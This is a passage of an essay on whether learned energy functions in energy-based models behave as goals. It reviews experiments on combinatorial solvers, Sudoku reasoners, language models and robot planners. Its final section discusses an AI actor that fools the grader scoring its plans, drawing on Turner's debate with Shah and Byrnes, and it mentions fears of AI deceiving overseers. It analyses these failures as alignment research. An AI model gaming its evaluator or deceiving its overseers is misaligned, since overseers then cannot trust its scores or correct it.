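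In *EnerGNN*, Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou (2026) ran a test close to devaluation on learned energies. They trained networks to assign an energy to a complete set of yes-or-no decisions. One task was choosing which of 16 candidate facilities should manufacture a cell therapy, and another was choosing which of 175 bids to accept in an auction where each item can be sold only once. They then kept the learned energy fixed, removed some of the facilities or bids that the best solution had used, and used an exact solver to find the lowest-energy set of decisions still allowed.

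With three facilities removed, the solution was within 1% of the new best value in 91% of cases. With 15 winning bids removed, about 60% of the original winners, it was within 1% in 96% of cases. These solutions also included changes beyond the removals. In the auctions, they differed from the original optimum in 41 decisions on average, and only 15 of those were the removals themselves.

They compared this with ConPaS and Neural Diving, two methods that use a network's predictions about the answer to narrow an exact solver's search. With 15 bids removed, ConPaS came within 1% of the new best value in 38% of cases, and Neural Diving did so in 4%. With three facilities removed, Neural Diving found a permissible solution only about half the time. A prediction of the best answer is much less useful when that answer is no longer available, while a score for complete answers can still identify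 the next best.

The exact solver always finds the energy's lowest allowed point, so any remaining error comes from the energy and not from the search. Using this solver makes the energy act as a goal by construction, so the results don't show whether a system's own descent would reach that point. The experiment tested whether the energy still ranks answers well after the best ones are ruled out. Training had prepared the energy for this by comparing many solutions of different quality, not only the best with the rest.

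### Building new problems from learned parts

A stricter kind of constraint change assembles a problem that the network was never trained on as a whole. If one energy is low when a first requirement holds and another is low when a second holds, their sum is low where both hold. According to Dai and Du, this sum can be read as a combined probability distribution only if each energy is an accurate log-probability up to a constant. The sum of energies trained in other ways is better read as an objective, whose minima satisfy all the requirements if the requirements are compatible.

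*Concept Learning with Energy-Based Models* (Mordatch, 2018) is an early example. The model represents a concept, such as "square", as an energy that depends on the positions of objects in a two-dimensional scene and on a mask that marks some of them. The energy is zero if the marked objects satisfy the concept and positive otherwise. If the program fixes the mask and runs noisy descent on the positions, it moves the marked objects into a square. If it fixes the positions and runs descent on the mask, it finds objects that already form a square. Adding the energies of two concepts combines the concepts.

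Mordatch trained some networks only to find objects and then tested them on moving objects, and he did the reverse with others. He measured performance on tasks with a single correct answer, moving an object to a particular location, and reports that learning carried over. This is hard to explain by a memorized route, because a sequence of changes to a mask is useless for moving objects. However, every run had only ten steps, and training backpropagated through them. Mordatch acknowledges that such short runs give biased samples, so the experiment does not show that objects came to rest at an energy minimum.

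Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, summed learned energies to solve larger problems. The eight-queens puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Their network learned from the eight rows of a single solved board. Training gave low energy to rows with exactly one queen and high energy to rows with none or several. To solve a whole board, they applied this energy to every row, column and diagonal and searched for an arrangement with a low total.

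The search, Parallel Energy Minimization (PEM), works on many candidate boards at once, which they call particles. At each step it

1. computes every particle's energy;
2. draws a new set of particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to exp(−E), so that low-energy boards tend to multiply and high-energy boards tend to disappear;
3. adds some noise to each;
4. moves each one downhill.

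With 1,024 particles, 97 of 100 runs produced a correct board. Four other neural solvers, trained on the same single board, produced between 12 and 41, depending on their settings. Part of this gap may come from training on one board, since Oarga and Du say that graph networks, the usual tool for such problems, need large and varied training sets. A rerun of the public code, reported in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues, 2026), solved 75 boards.

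Even 75 is good evidence that the network had not memorized a route to the answer, because it had never trained on a column or a diagonal. The system also did not just reproduce its training board. Among 100 correct boards from one set of runs, 37 were different.

The evidence is weaker for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-variable clauses. Oarga and Du trained an energy on single clauses and added these energies together to score a whole problem. Their system solved 91 of 100 problems with 20 variables, while the best earlier neural solver solved 58. With 50 variables, the scores were 43 and 37. But the system reached 91 only with extra training on complete problems. Using energies learned from single clauses alone, it solved 57, about as many as the earlier solver.

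These experiments measured task success, which can differ from minimising the summed energy, as Oarga and Du's eight-queens experiment shows. They reused the row energy for diagonals, so it favours exactly one queen on every diagonal, whereas the rules also allow empty diagonals. A chessboard has 15 diagonals in each direction and only eight queens, so every correct solution leaves some diagonals empty and is penalised. They report that this still worked better than training a separate energy for diagonals. A researcher testing the goal reading must therefore predict the endpoint from the summed energy, not the rules of chess.

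### Failures of the energy and failures of the search

When a run ends with a wrong answer, the energy may be lowest at the wrong place, or the search may have failed to find the lowest place. Oarga and Du's results directly show the second problem. They kept the energy the same and tried six search methods on the four-queens puzzle. PEM with eight particles solved 99 of 100. The other five, including Langevin dynamics and the usual procedure for diffusion models, each solved between 5 and 12. Someone who had tried only those five might have concluded that the energy was useless.

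Comparing energies helps to locate the problem. Oarga and Du measured the average energy of several kinds of eight-queens board, and of the boards that PEM found:

| Board | Average energy |
|---|---|
| Eight queens placed at random | 151.4 |
| One queen in the wrong place | 137.3 |
| Found with 2 particles | 136.6 |
| Found with 256 particles | 131.8 |
| Correct | 130.8 |

With two particles, the search ended at about the same energy as a board with one misplaced queen. Correct boards had lower energy, so the energy function ranked them properly, but the search didn't find them.

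Adding energies can create this difficulty. Roketlishvili and colleagues give a one-variable example, the sum of (y² − 1)² and α(y − 1)², where α is a positive weight. The first energy is lowest at −1 and 1, and the second only at 1, so their sum is lowest at 1. But with α = 0.1, there is another minimum at −0.947, where the total energy is about 0.39 instead of 0. Descent from −1.5 with small steps will stop there. This second minimum disappears once α reaches 0.5, so whether the search gets trapped can depend on the weight.

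In models with a decoder, the decoding can also go wrong. Roketlishvili and colleagues separate the causes by measuring how far one more step would move the final state, how close its values are to whole decisions, and how much decoding raises the energy. Applied to the goal reading, their approach gives the following cases:

| Finding at the end of the run | Likely cause | Counts against the goal reading? |
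|---|---|---|
| Another step would still move the state a long way | The search has not settled | Yes, if the run had enough steps |
| The state is at a minimum, but a lower one exists | The search got trapped | No, but the lowest minimum did not fix the endpoint |
| No lower energy exists, and the answer is wrong | The energy is wrong | No |
| The state has low energy, but the decoded answer has high energy | The decoder changed the result | No |

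Proving that no lower energy exists may require an exact solver, as in *EnerGNN*, and this can take too long for large problems. If a researcher only has approximate searches, finding a candidate with lower energy still shows that the search failed, but not finding one doesn't prove that it succeeded.

Roketlishvili and colleagues tried to remove traps by restricting each learned energy to be convex, or bowl-shaped, without separate valleys. A sum of convex energies with positive weights is also convex, so adding constraints cannot create a trap. Their system solved all 100 eight-queens boards when they ran it from 64 starting points and kept the result with the lowest energy. On small random graphs, where the task is to colour connected points differently, it left an average of 2.2 conflicts, compared with 8.6 for Oarga and Du's system.

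If two different boards both have the lowest possible energy under a convex function, then so does every blend of them, such as a state with half a queen in each of their squares. Eight queens has many correct boards, so a convex energy that gave them all the lowest value would have a large flat bottom. This matters for the goal reading because the energy would determine only that the run ends somewhere on the flat bottom, while the start and the decoder would determine which board comes out. Roketlishvili and colleagues add a small random tilt to break such ties, and they acknowledge that flat regions and fractional states are a drawback of the approach.

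### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James distinguishes minds from mechanisms by how they respond to an obstacle. Iron filings drawn to a magnet press against a card that covers it and stay there. Romeo, drawn to Juliet, climbs over a wall built between them or finds another way round. James writes that for the filings "the path is fixed", while for the lover "it is the end which is fixed". In an example just before this one, which The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes, bubbles rising through water stay caught under an upturned jar because they don't go back down towards the rim.

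James's contrast divides systems differently from the contrast between the heuristic and goal readings, though the two sound similar. The filings' energy has a minimum at the magnet, and they will reach the magnet from many directions if nothing is in the way. In this respect they resemble System A more than System B. They fail James's test because they cannot move away from the magnet to get closer to it later.

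Plain descent has the same limitation. For example, the bowl-shaped energy ½(a² + b²) is lowest at the origin. If a wall covers the region where a is between −2 and −1 and b is between −2 and 2, a candidate that starts at (−4, 1) and takes small steps will slide along the wall to (−2, 0) and stop there, with an energy of 2. A path around the wall exists, but it passes a corner where the energy is 4, and descent never moves to a higher energy.

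Stopping at the wall is consistent with the goal reading, because (−2, 0) is a minimum among the candidates that the wall leaves available. But the system would stop there whether or not a better answer lay beyond the wall, so plain descent gives evidence only about the minima it can reach downhill from its start, not about the lowest minimum overall. A researcher testing such a system should therefore move the minimum within the valley, by adding a gentle slope or forbidding the old answer from one side, and leave a downhill route to the new minimum.

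Other searches can get past walls in different ways. Strong enough noise can carry a candidate over a rise. An exact solver doesn't follow a path, so a wall can't block it. A search that starts from many places may only appear to go round the wall, because some of its candidates started on the far side and the program kept the best result. In all these cases, the programmers supplied the ability to get past the wall, and the learned energy determined where the search ended up. The control that swaps in another problem's energy can test this, because the system should still get past the wall but end up somewhere else.

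## Third test: running more optimization steps

The third test runs the descent for more steps while keeping the problem, the starting point and the energy function the same. If the energy function acts as a goal, the extra steps should bring the candidate closer to a minimum, where it should then stay. If the function acts as a heuristic, the candidate should keep moving past the point where it normally stops.

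### Plotting a long run

The researcher freezes the weights, keeps the usual step size, switches off any stopping rule and runs each problem for at least ten times as many steps as training used. The researcher then plots energy, movement and task success against the number of steps and checks whether any of them changes once the run passes the number of steps used in training.

Both example systems normally stop after ten steps. If they continue, this happens:

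| Steps | y in System A | Last move in System A | y in System B | Last move in System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.216 | 1.46 | 0.292 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 0.036 | 2.92 | 0.292 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.001 | 5.83 | 0.292 |
| 40 | 3.00 | below 0.000001 | 11.66 | 0.292 |

At 20 steps, System B's answer is almost twice the correct one. But its energy has fallen from −2.83 to −5.67, so someone who plotted only the energy would think the system was still improving.

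Twenty steps may be too few to diagnose other systems. Suppose the energy is 0.107(y − 6)², with the same start and step size. After ten steps the candidate is at 2.91, which is close enough to count as correct, and after twenty it is at 4.41. So far this resembles System B, but the moves are shrinking, and after 100 steps the candidate has almost stopped at 5.99. This energy does act as a goal, but its minimum is in the wrong place. A training procedure that stopped after ten steps would not have revealed the error.

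| Energy | Movement | Task success | What this suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, then levels off | Nearly stops | Rises, then levels off | The run reaches a minimum, and the minimum is a right answer | Whether a matched model without an energy does the same |
| Falls, then levels off | Nearly stops | Falls | The energy has a target that differs from the task | Whether the energy or the decoder is at fault |
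| Keeps falling, or wanders | Continues | Peaks near the training limit | The system learned a route of fixed length | Whether halving the step size doubles the steps needed |
| Flat | Almost none | No change | The run had already converged, or the energy is flat | Other starts, and the energy of wrong answers |

If the system adds noise, movement levels off at the size of the noise, so the researcher also has to check whether the average position over many steps keeps changing. An average over many problems can also hide changes in individual ones. If accuracy stays at 80% while a tenth of the puzzles go from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right, the system hasn't settled. The researcher should count both kinds of change.

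A longer run also gives a noisy system more chances to find the answer by luck. To measure this effect, the researcher can compare one long run with several short runs from different starting points, keeping the total number of steps the same.

### Early results on harder problems

Du and colleagues designed their 2022 model, IREM, to take more steps on harder problems. At test time it keeps descending until its energy has stopped changing for several steps. On System B, this rule would never end the run. They trained IREM on small or easy problems and tested it on larger or harder ones. On harder addition problems, its error was 0.002, compared with 0.16 for the best alternative and 0.70 for a network that answers in one pass. On shortest paths in larger graphs, its error was 0.046, compared with 0.108 for the best alternative. It had almost no advantage on inverting harder matrices, with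 an error of 0.208 against 0.212.

These comparisons show that the method as a whole can handle harder problems. They are weaker evidence about minima, because they compare different models rather than the same model after different numbers of steps. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) trained a model on the slopes around noisy answers. They also ran it for more steps on harder problems, and reported that this let it solve harder Sudoku puzzles and find paths in larger graphs than those in training. That model uses a sequence of energies, and for this test the extra steps would have to be on the last one.

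### What the 29% figure measures

Gladstone and colleagues applied the idea to language. Their Energy-Based Transformer starts from a random guess about the next token (a word or piece of a word) and improves the guess by descent. In the experiments on extra computation, they trained the model with only two or three descent steps, because longer descents made training unstable.

Gladstone and colleagues' best-known result is that extra computation improves their model's performance on language by up to 29%. They measure performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The 29% is the largest reduction they found in an experiment on four datasets that differ from the training text, compared with the same model using the least computation that gives a prediction. In the original abstract, they described the gain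 as 29% more than that of the Transformer++, a standard modern transformer. The Transformer++ gains nothing by this measure because it makes one pass per token and can't use extra computation. In the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, they give the figure as "up to 29%".

The figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the energy-based model is than a transformer. In a separate comparison with a transformer, the energy-based model did slightly worse on its training text. Its perplexity was 5% to 13% lower than the transformer's on three of the four datasets and slightly higher on the fourth.

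The 29% also combines two uses of the energy: descending for longer, and producing several predictions and keeping the one with the lowest energy. Only the first is a test of extra steps. Gladstone and colleagues separated the two on one dataset, a task about matching brackets, while removing parts of the training procedure:

| Training procedure | Gain from more steps | Gain from more steps and choosing the lowest energy |
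|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| Fixed step size | −1.47% | 0.19% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

With the complete procedure, more than half of the gain depends on choosing between predictions. Running more steps gave no gain when training used a fixed number of steps, and made predictions slightly worse when training used a fixed step size. Extra steps helped this model only because its training had varied the number and size of the steps.

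The last two rows are harder to interpret. The replay buffer was supposed to improve the energy near its minima, yet the model without it gained twice as much from extra steps. This may be because each percentage is relative to the same model's starting performance, so a model that starts out worse has more to gain. A researcher should plot the perplexities as well as the percentages.

Gladstone and colleagues count each descent step as one forward pass, but a step takes more computation than that because it also needs a backward pass to find the slope, and the network has to process both the text and the predictions. They estimate that training with two descent steps takes about 6.7 times as much computation as training a standard transformer. By the same method of counting, one descent step at test time takes about as much computation as six ordinary forward passes, so three steps on each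 of five candidates would take as much as 90.

A fall in perplexity also doesn't show that the predictions have converged. The energy quickly reached a low level for easy tokens such as "the", but for harder ones such as "fox" it stayed higher and did not converge over the steps shown. The prediction with the lowest energy was also not always the best. Early in training, choosing the lowest-energy candidate from ten sometimes gave worse results than choosing from two, probably because an error in the energy function gave one of the ten too low an energy. Safety researchers worry about this problem in learned evaluators generally.

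### Sudoku runs far beyond the training limit

Chen and colleagues provide a much longer step curve for their Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR). They count in iterations, each a block of descent steps. During training, each run lasted at most four iterations, or 78 steps. At test time, each iteration had 21 steps, and the longest runs lasted 64 iterations, or 1,344 steps.

They tested it on 422,786 very hard Sudoku puzzles, where an answer counts only if every cell is right. Among the networks they compared it with are HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller network that also updates an internal state repeatedly. Neither has an energy. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with one run per puzzle:

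| Iterations | EBR | TRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.0 | 79.3 | 50.4 |
| 16 | 96.8 | 83.6 | 56.8 |
| 32 | 98.7 | 86.6 | 60.2 |
| 64 | 99.4 | – | – |
| 128 | – | 90.4 | 63.8 |
| 320 | – | 92.1 | 65.4 |

Each doubling cuts EBR's error rate by more than half, from 8.0% to 0.6% over the whole range. TRM's error rate falls by only about a fifth at each of its first two doublings. But TRM and HRM do improve, so a rising curve is not specific to energy descent. (Chen and colleagues took these two models' results from an earlier paper, and an iteration involves different computations in each model.)

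The results with early stopping are more informative about minima. When the program stopped each run once the gradient fell below 0.2, runs lasted 5.6 iterations on average, and accuracy was 99.4%, the same as when every run continued to 64, as we would expect if the states were at rest. A much looser threshold of 5 ended runs after about two iterations and cut accuracy to 74%. The averages also show that most puzzles need few iterations, though the long runs matter for a difficult minority.

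More steps may help this minority either by letting the state approach a minimum or by giving the noisy descent more attempts. In Chen and colleagues' data, one run of 64 iterations solved 99.4% of puzzles. Eight separate runs of eight iterations, the same total, solved 99.6% when the program kept the endpoint with the lowest energy. The difference is within the variation between training seeds, so extra attempts seem to explain the gain about as well as longer descent does.

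The noise schedule may also complicate this test. On Sudoku, the program lowers the noise from 0.4 to 0.05 during the run. If it stretches this schedule to fit a longer run, the noise falls more slowly, which often helps a search by itself. To isolate the effect of the extra steps, a researcher would finish the usual schedule and then continue with the noise at 0.05.

With five runs of 64 iterations per puzzle, the lowest-energy endpoint was right 99.9% of the time, nearly as often as the best possible choice would be. Choosing the endpoint with the smallest gradient worked less well, because some runs converge to wrong answers. No term in the training loss uses the energy's value, so training did not directly teach the model to rank endpoints.

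### When training rewards stopping

The convergence term in EBR's loss, however, directly rewards a large part of what the third test looks for. Chen and colleagues measure r, the average distance the state moves in the last two steps of a block as a fraction of the state's size, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ))

For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05. The loss adds a multiple of −ln p when the answer is correct and of −ln(1 − p) when it is wrong. If the state still moves by 45% of its size, p is 0.018, and a correct answer incurs a penalty of 4.02. If it moves by 5%, the penalty is 0.02. These penalties are reversed for a wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the system to keep moving until it finds the solution and then stop.

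Under this rule, even fairly aimless movement would produce a rising curve, because puzzles would leave the unsolved group and never return. The pass is still good evidence that correct answers are attractors, or at least last for a very long time. Training applied the loss to 1,000 puzzles and altered versions of them, for at most four blocks. At test time the answers held on new puzzles and for up to 64 blocks, so the network did not just learn to stop moving at a certain point on familiar puzzles. The pass is weaker evidence that the energy makes the answers stable, because Huang and colleagues' Equilibrium Reasoner also learned stable answers and has no energy function.

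Chen and colleagues' ablations, in which they changed one part of the model or its training at a time, come closer to that question:

| Change | Accuracy with one run (%) | Accuracy when choosing from five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96 | 99.79 |
| Learned update in place of energy descent | 60.05 | 76.59 |
| Fixed step size in training | 97.59 | 99.39 |
| No convergence term in the loss | 45.32 | 63.12 |
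| Learned halting head in place of the convergence term | 92.42 | 95.56 |
| Two candidates per puzzle in training | 99.36 | 99.90 |
| Three candidates | 99.17 | 99.78 |
| Four candidates | 99.27 | 99.70 |

Each row comes from a single training seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the large ones deserve attention.

Replacing descent with a learned update lowered the share of puzzles solved by 39 points, to 60%. The control kept almost everything else, including the noise, state normalization and stopping rule, and had nearly the same number of parameters. Within this design, the energy clearly matters. But other networks without an energy do better. TRM solves 87.4% of the puzzles, and Looped Flows, which also refines its answer repeatedly, solves 97.9%. Both have several times as many parameters as the control and their own training methods, whereas the control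 used EBR's.

Removing the convergence term was even more damaging, reducing accuracy to 45.32%. Chen and colleagues blame overfitting, which they say the convergence term prevents when the model has no other way to halt. When they added a halting head like those in HRM and TRM, a small extra output that learns when to stop, accuracy returned to 92.42%. So energy descent can solve most of the puzzles without a direct reward for keeping correct states still, and the 45.32% reflects the loss of both that reward and a way to halt.

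This halting-head version would be the better subject for the third test. A researcher could switch off the head, run the model for 64 iterations and check whether its correct states stay where they are. If they did, training on the loss couldn't explain it, so the result would be stronger evidence for the goal reading than the original model's pass.

The last three rows involve a training method that runs several descents on each puzzle and trains on the one whose answer is closest to the solution. On Sudoku this made little difference. On the eight-queens puzzle, which has many solutions, accuracy with one run rose from 65.4% to 72.2%. It reached 100% when training also compared each candidate with the nearest valid solution instead of a single stored one. A loss that treats only one solution as correct pushes the system away from other correct solutions, and running more optimization steps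 on the resulting energy would not fix that.

### Lower energy and worse answers

Chen and colleagues also found that one of their energy functions had the wrong target. Their maze energy is the sum of one number per cell. When these numbers could be negative, the network learned negative values for cells on the path, so a long detour could have lower energy than the shortest route. Searching more thoroughly for the lowest energy would then have led to longer paths. They prevented this by changing the formula so that no cell could contribute a negative amount, and path cells then contributed more than open ones.

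The measure of success can also mislead, as the maze task shows. The benchmark counts only one labelled path as correct, chosen by a fixed order of directions, even when other paths are equally short. EBR matched the labelled path in 87.4% of mazes but found a shortest path in 94.1%. If a candidate moved from the labelled path to another shortest one during a long run, the benchmark would record a failure even though the new path was just as short.

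Research on image generation had already produced a clear example in 2019, when Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues published *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. (MCMC is a family of random sampling methods that includes Langevin dynamics.) They found that when an energy function was trained with short sampling runs, similarly short runs could later turn noise into realistic images. When the sampling continued, the energy fell further and the images became unrealistic, often with oversaturated colours. The short runs could generate realistic images even though the energy function's low points were far from real images.

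They also showed that training with carefully tuned noise could fix this, producing energies whose long runs still gave realistic images. The failure therefore came from how researchers had trained these models and was not inherent to learned energies. Short runs look good with both kinds of energy, so only a long run can distinguish them.

*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) describes a model for logic problems that gives poor answers even as its energy falls. An encoder turns the problem into a list of numbers, and a decoder can turn such a list into an answer. Between the two, a planner adjusts a sequence of eight internal states by descent on an energy, which measures how well the states fit the problem and each other. The decoder then reads the last state. On 3-SAT problems with five variables, decoding the encoder's output directly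 scored about 95%. After planning, the score was about 56%, although the energy fell steadily in all the examples plotted.

Johansson's main explanation is that the decoder was trained only on the encoder's outputs, so it could not decode the states that the planner produced. The energy was also an unreliable guide to correctness. The energy function was trained to assign lower energy to reference sequences than to noisy copies of them, without any information about the decoded answers, and its correlation with the score was weak throughout. Runs for different formulas also ended in the same small region. If that region is a low-energy basin, as Johansson believes, the goal reading may well be true of this model, but the target would have almost nothing to do with the problem.

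The evidence is preliminary, however. The paper is a small preprint by a single author, and it describes six sets of ablations without giving their results. These include tests of the two proposed remedies: training the decoder on planned states as well, and penalizing states that move too far from the encoder's output.

Johansson also describes the course of the score inconsistently. In one passage it falls steadily during planning, and in another it stays constant for 200 steps while the energy falls. The starting states may explain this. Only the first of the eight states starts at the encoder's output. The others start as small random numbers, and the decoder reads the eighth. The decoder's answers could therefore be poor before planning begins. If so, the drop from 95% to 56% would come from reading a different state, not from descending the energy. Plotting the eighth state's score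 from step 0 would show whether it is already low at the start.

Johansson defines the score as the share of clauses satisfied, which makes the results puzzling. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so random guesses should satisfy about 87.5% of clauses. If the definition is right, the planner did much worse than guessing, and the direct method did only moderately better. A score of 56% would be less surprising if it measured something stricter, such as the share of problems solved completely.

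On arithmetic, the energy barely changed during planning, and its final value correlated only weakly with the size of the error (0.073). The answers were poor with or without planning, so the lack of change can't mean that the system had already converged on good answers. On shortest paths, the energy fell smoothly in every example plotted, yet all the methods scored between 0% and 3%.

### When the first guess is already good

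A flat step curve can also mean that the system started at its end point. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) presents language models that behave this way. These Attractor Models have no energy function, but they do iterate toward a fixed point. A large network makes a first guess about the next token, and a smaller network refines it repeatedly until the guess almost stops changing.

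Once trained, the models at all three sizes performed best after a single refinement step, and even their unrefined first guesses were at or near final quality. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this effect "equilibrium internalization", because training moves the first guess towards the fixed point until the solver barely changes it. In the same experiment, Parcae, a language model that loops through some of its layers, kept improving for about eight loops.

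Someone who saw only the step curve might conclude that the refining network was useless. In small models trained for comparison, however, the quality of the first guess made a large difference:

| Start of the refinement | Perplexity | Average number of steps | Share of runs that converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed first guess | 34.05 | 8.4 | 99.7% |
| Random noise | 41.26 | 13.6 | 78.9% |
| All zeros | 43.87 | 14.8 | 71.3% |

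To interpret a flat curve, a researcher needs to know where an already trained refining network would go from a bad start. The table doesn't show this, because it compares models trained with different starts. It shows only that a good first guess helps during training.

Changing the start in such a model takes some care, because the proposal is both the starting state and an input that identifies the problem for the refining network at every step. When Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained a version that used the proposal only as a starting state, just 12.4% of runs converged. The test should therefore keep the proposal as an input and replace only the starting state, for example with noise or with the proposal for a different text. If the new run returns to the old endpoint, the original curve was flat because the model had already converged. If the state stays near its new start, the proposal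 determined the original endpoint, and the optimization steps changed little.

The same check applies to an energy-based model that starts from a good guess, but the researcher can also compute the energy of the guess and of several wrong answers. If they all have about the same energy, as on Johansson's arithmetic problems, the energy can't guide extra steps toward a better answer. If the guess has a much lower energy, the researcher can start the descent from the wrong answers and plot the step curve again. Anil and colleagues' results suggest that a model that reaches the same end state from these different starts will also make good use of extra steps, as was true of the networks they tested.

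## What a passed test shows about inner objectives and goals in the world

If a trained model passes all three tests and the controls rule out the rival explanations, the minima of its energy determine where it ends up, at least on the kinds of problem the researcher tried. Whether the model has an inner objective depends on what counts as one. Some researchers look for a certain structure inside the system, and others look for a certain pattern across its behaviour.

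### Two standards for having an objective

On the structural view, a system counts as an optimizer if it has an explicit objective and a search, as in the 2019 definition. An energy-based model has both by construction. A passed test also shows that the search reaches low-energy points and stays there because their energy is low.

The best argument for stopping there is that nothing is left to explain. If a researcher adds a term to the energy, calculates the new minimum and then finds the model there, the energy explains the endpoint much as a chess program's scoring function explains its moves. A chess program can only choose moves, but it still seems to have an objective, though a narrow one. The structural view is also practical because researchers can study an explicit energy before anyone deploys the model, instead of waiting for it to cause trouble.

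On the behavioural view, a goal has to organize what a system does across many situations. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) list signs of human goal-directedness from psychology: weighing the consequences of actions, acting consistently with the goal, attending to relevant information and ignoring distractions. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

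The strongest support for this view comes from the reason people worry about inner objectives. They fear a system that keeps pursuing its objective in new circumstances by means nobody planned for, such as acquiring resources or deceiving its overseers. A loop that moves an internal state downhill has no such means. It can't look anything up, ask for more steps or protect its energy function from being changed. By this standard, the three tests vary too little, since they change the state, the constraints and the length of the run, but not the kind of task.

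Both views can be right about different predictions. We can use the structural view to predict where the search will end among the candidates it has. The behavioural view concerns what the system would do with options it has never had, and a passed test is evidence about this only if the energy function can score those options.

### A puzzle solver and a robot

The energy in Chen and colleagues' Sudoku model depends on one puzzle and the model's internal state, and the search can lower it only by changing that state. The search's candidates do not include copying the answer from a website or persuading the user to submit an easier puzzle, so the energy assigns these actions no value, high or low. Nothing carries over to the next puzzle, which has a different energy landscape. Even a perfect test result would support only a claim about which internal states the model settles into.

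In a planner, the candidates are actions. Yann LeCun set out a design of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). An encoder turns the current observation into an internal state s₀. A world model predicts the next state from the current one and a proposed action, and a cost module assigns an energy C to each predicted state. The planner then looks for the actions that minimize the total:

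E(a₁, …, a_T) = C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where each s_t is the predicted result of taking action a_t in state s_{t−1}

The system carries out the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. The encoder and the world model are trained. The cost has two parts. One is an intrinsic cost, which acts something like pain or hunger; designers hard-wire it, and training never changes it. The other is a critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost further into the future.

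V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, puts a simpler version of this into practice. It is a joint-embedding model, meaning that it learns to predict an internal representation of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. After training an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, the developers froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, so that it could predict how the representation changes when the arm moves. To give the robot a task, a user supplies a picture of the desired result. The energy of a sequence of actions is the distance between two representations:

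E(a₁, …, a_T) = |predicted representation after the actions − representation of the goal picture|

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. To find a low energy, the program samples many sequences of actions, keeps the best ones, samples new sequences near them and repeats. It then performs the first action and starts again from what the camera shows.

The puzzle solver's learned energy therefore isn't about the world. The robot's energy is about the world, and training didn't set its target, though it did influence what counts as reaching that target. If the encoder gave almost identical representations to a cup near the edge of a table and a cup just over the edge, both would have almost the same energy. In LeCun's design, the critic is the natural place to look for an objective that differs from the designers' own, because an error in its predictions changes which futures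 the planner chooses.

A planner can also be tested in two places. Tests of the inner search check whether the chosen actions minimize the predicted energy. The outer loop of acting and observing can be tested for whether the world ends up in the state the energy favours. Suppose a robot on a line has to reach position 3 and chooses its move a to minimize (p + a − 3)², where p is its position. If the motors carry it only 80% as far as the world model predicts, it goes from 0 to 2.4, then 2.88, then 2.976, because replanning after each move makes up for the wrong prediction. But if the position sensor reads 0.5 too high, the robot settles at 2.5 while the sensor shows 3 and the energy is zero. Its inner search passes every test, and its outer loop would too if the researcher measured success with the same sensor.

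### High marks and good outcomes

A robot that gets a perfect score in the wrong place is a mild case of a problem that the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner described in 2022. He considered designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the designers want diamonds, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the actor's only goal is a high score. The actor would then favor a plan that tricks the grader into an enormous estimate, even if the plan would produce no diamonds.

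Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the son cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he has a reason to look for ways to fool her judgement. In the other, he cares about working hard. Before class he notices that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him later, so he makes an excuse and walks away. This boy also compares plans and picks the one that seems best to him, but he isn't aiming for a high rating. Turner's argument concerns the first boy's motives and doesn't depend on physical tampering, because an actor can exploit a mistake in the grader's judgement without touching the grader.

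In a follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues that values of the second kind need not withstand every possible trick, because they direct the agent's search rather than serve as its target. An agent that values learning and can think about its own thinking will avoid plans that merely fool it into thinking it has learned something, since it would learn less that way.

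Rohin Shah objected that this moves the difficulty to the point where someone instils the values. If trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, the agent may come to value pictures, and it will pursue them as hard as any actor pursues its grader's marks. The boy who was supposed to value hard work might value difficulty instead, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Shah added that a grader needn't be perfect, only good enough that this particular actor can't find its errors.

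Turner replied that slightly wrong values do less damage than a slightly wrong grader. An agent with roughly the right values still gets roughly the right things, but one badly overrated plan in a vast space of plans is enough to ruin a design that relies on a grader. Another participant argued that the grader design adds a second problem to the one Shah raised, since the designers must instil the intended motive in the actor and also build a grader that it can't fool. Shah doubted that building the grader adds much work, because he thinks instilling values well also requires the machinery for evaluating plans well.

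Steven Byrnes thought the conflict remained in Turner's preferred design but was less visible. The programmer and the AI each want diamonds as they understand them, and where their understandings differ, the programmer sees an exploit in what the AI considers a clever new way of making diamonds. After further discussion, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He clarified that he objected to systems in which the actor optimizes mainly or only the grader's output.

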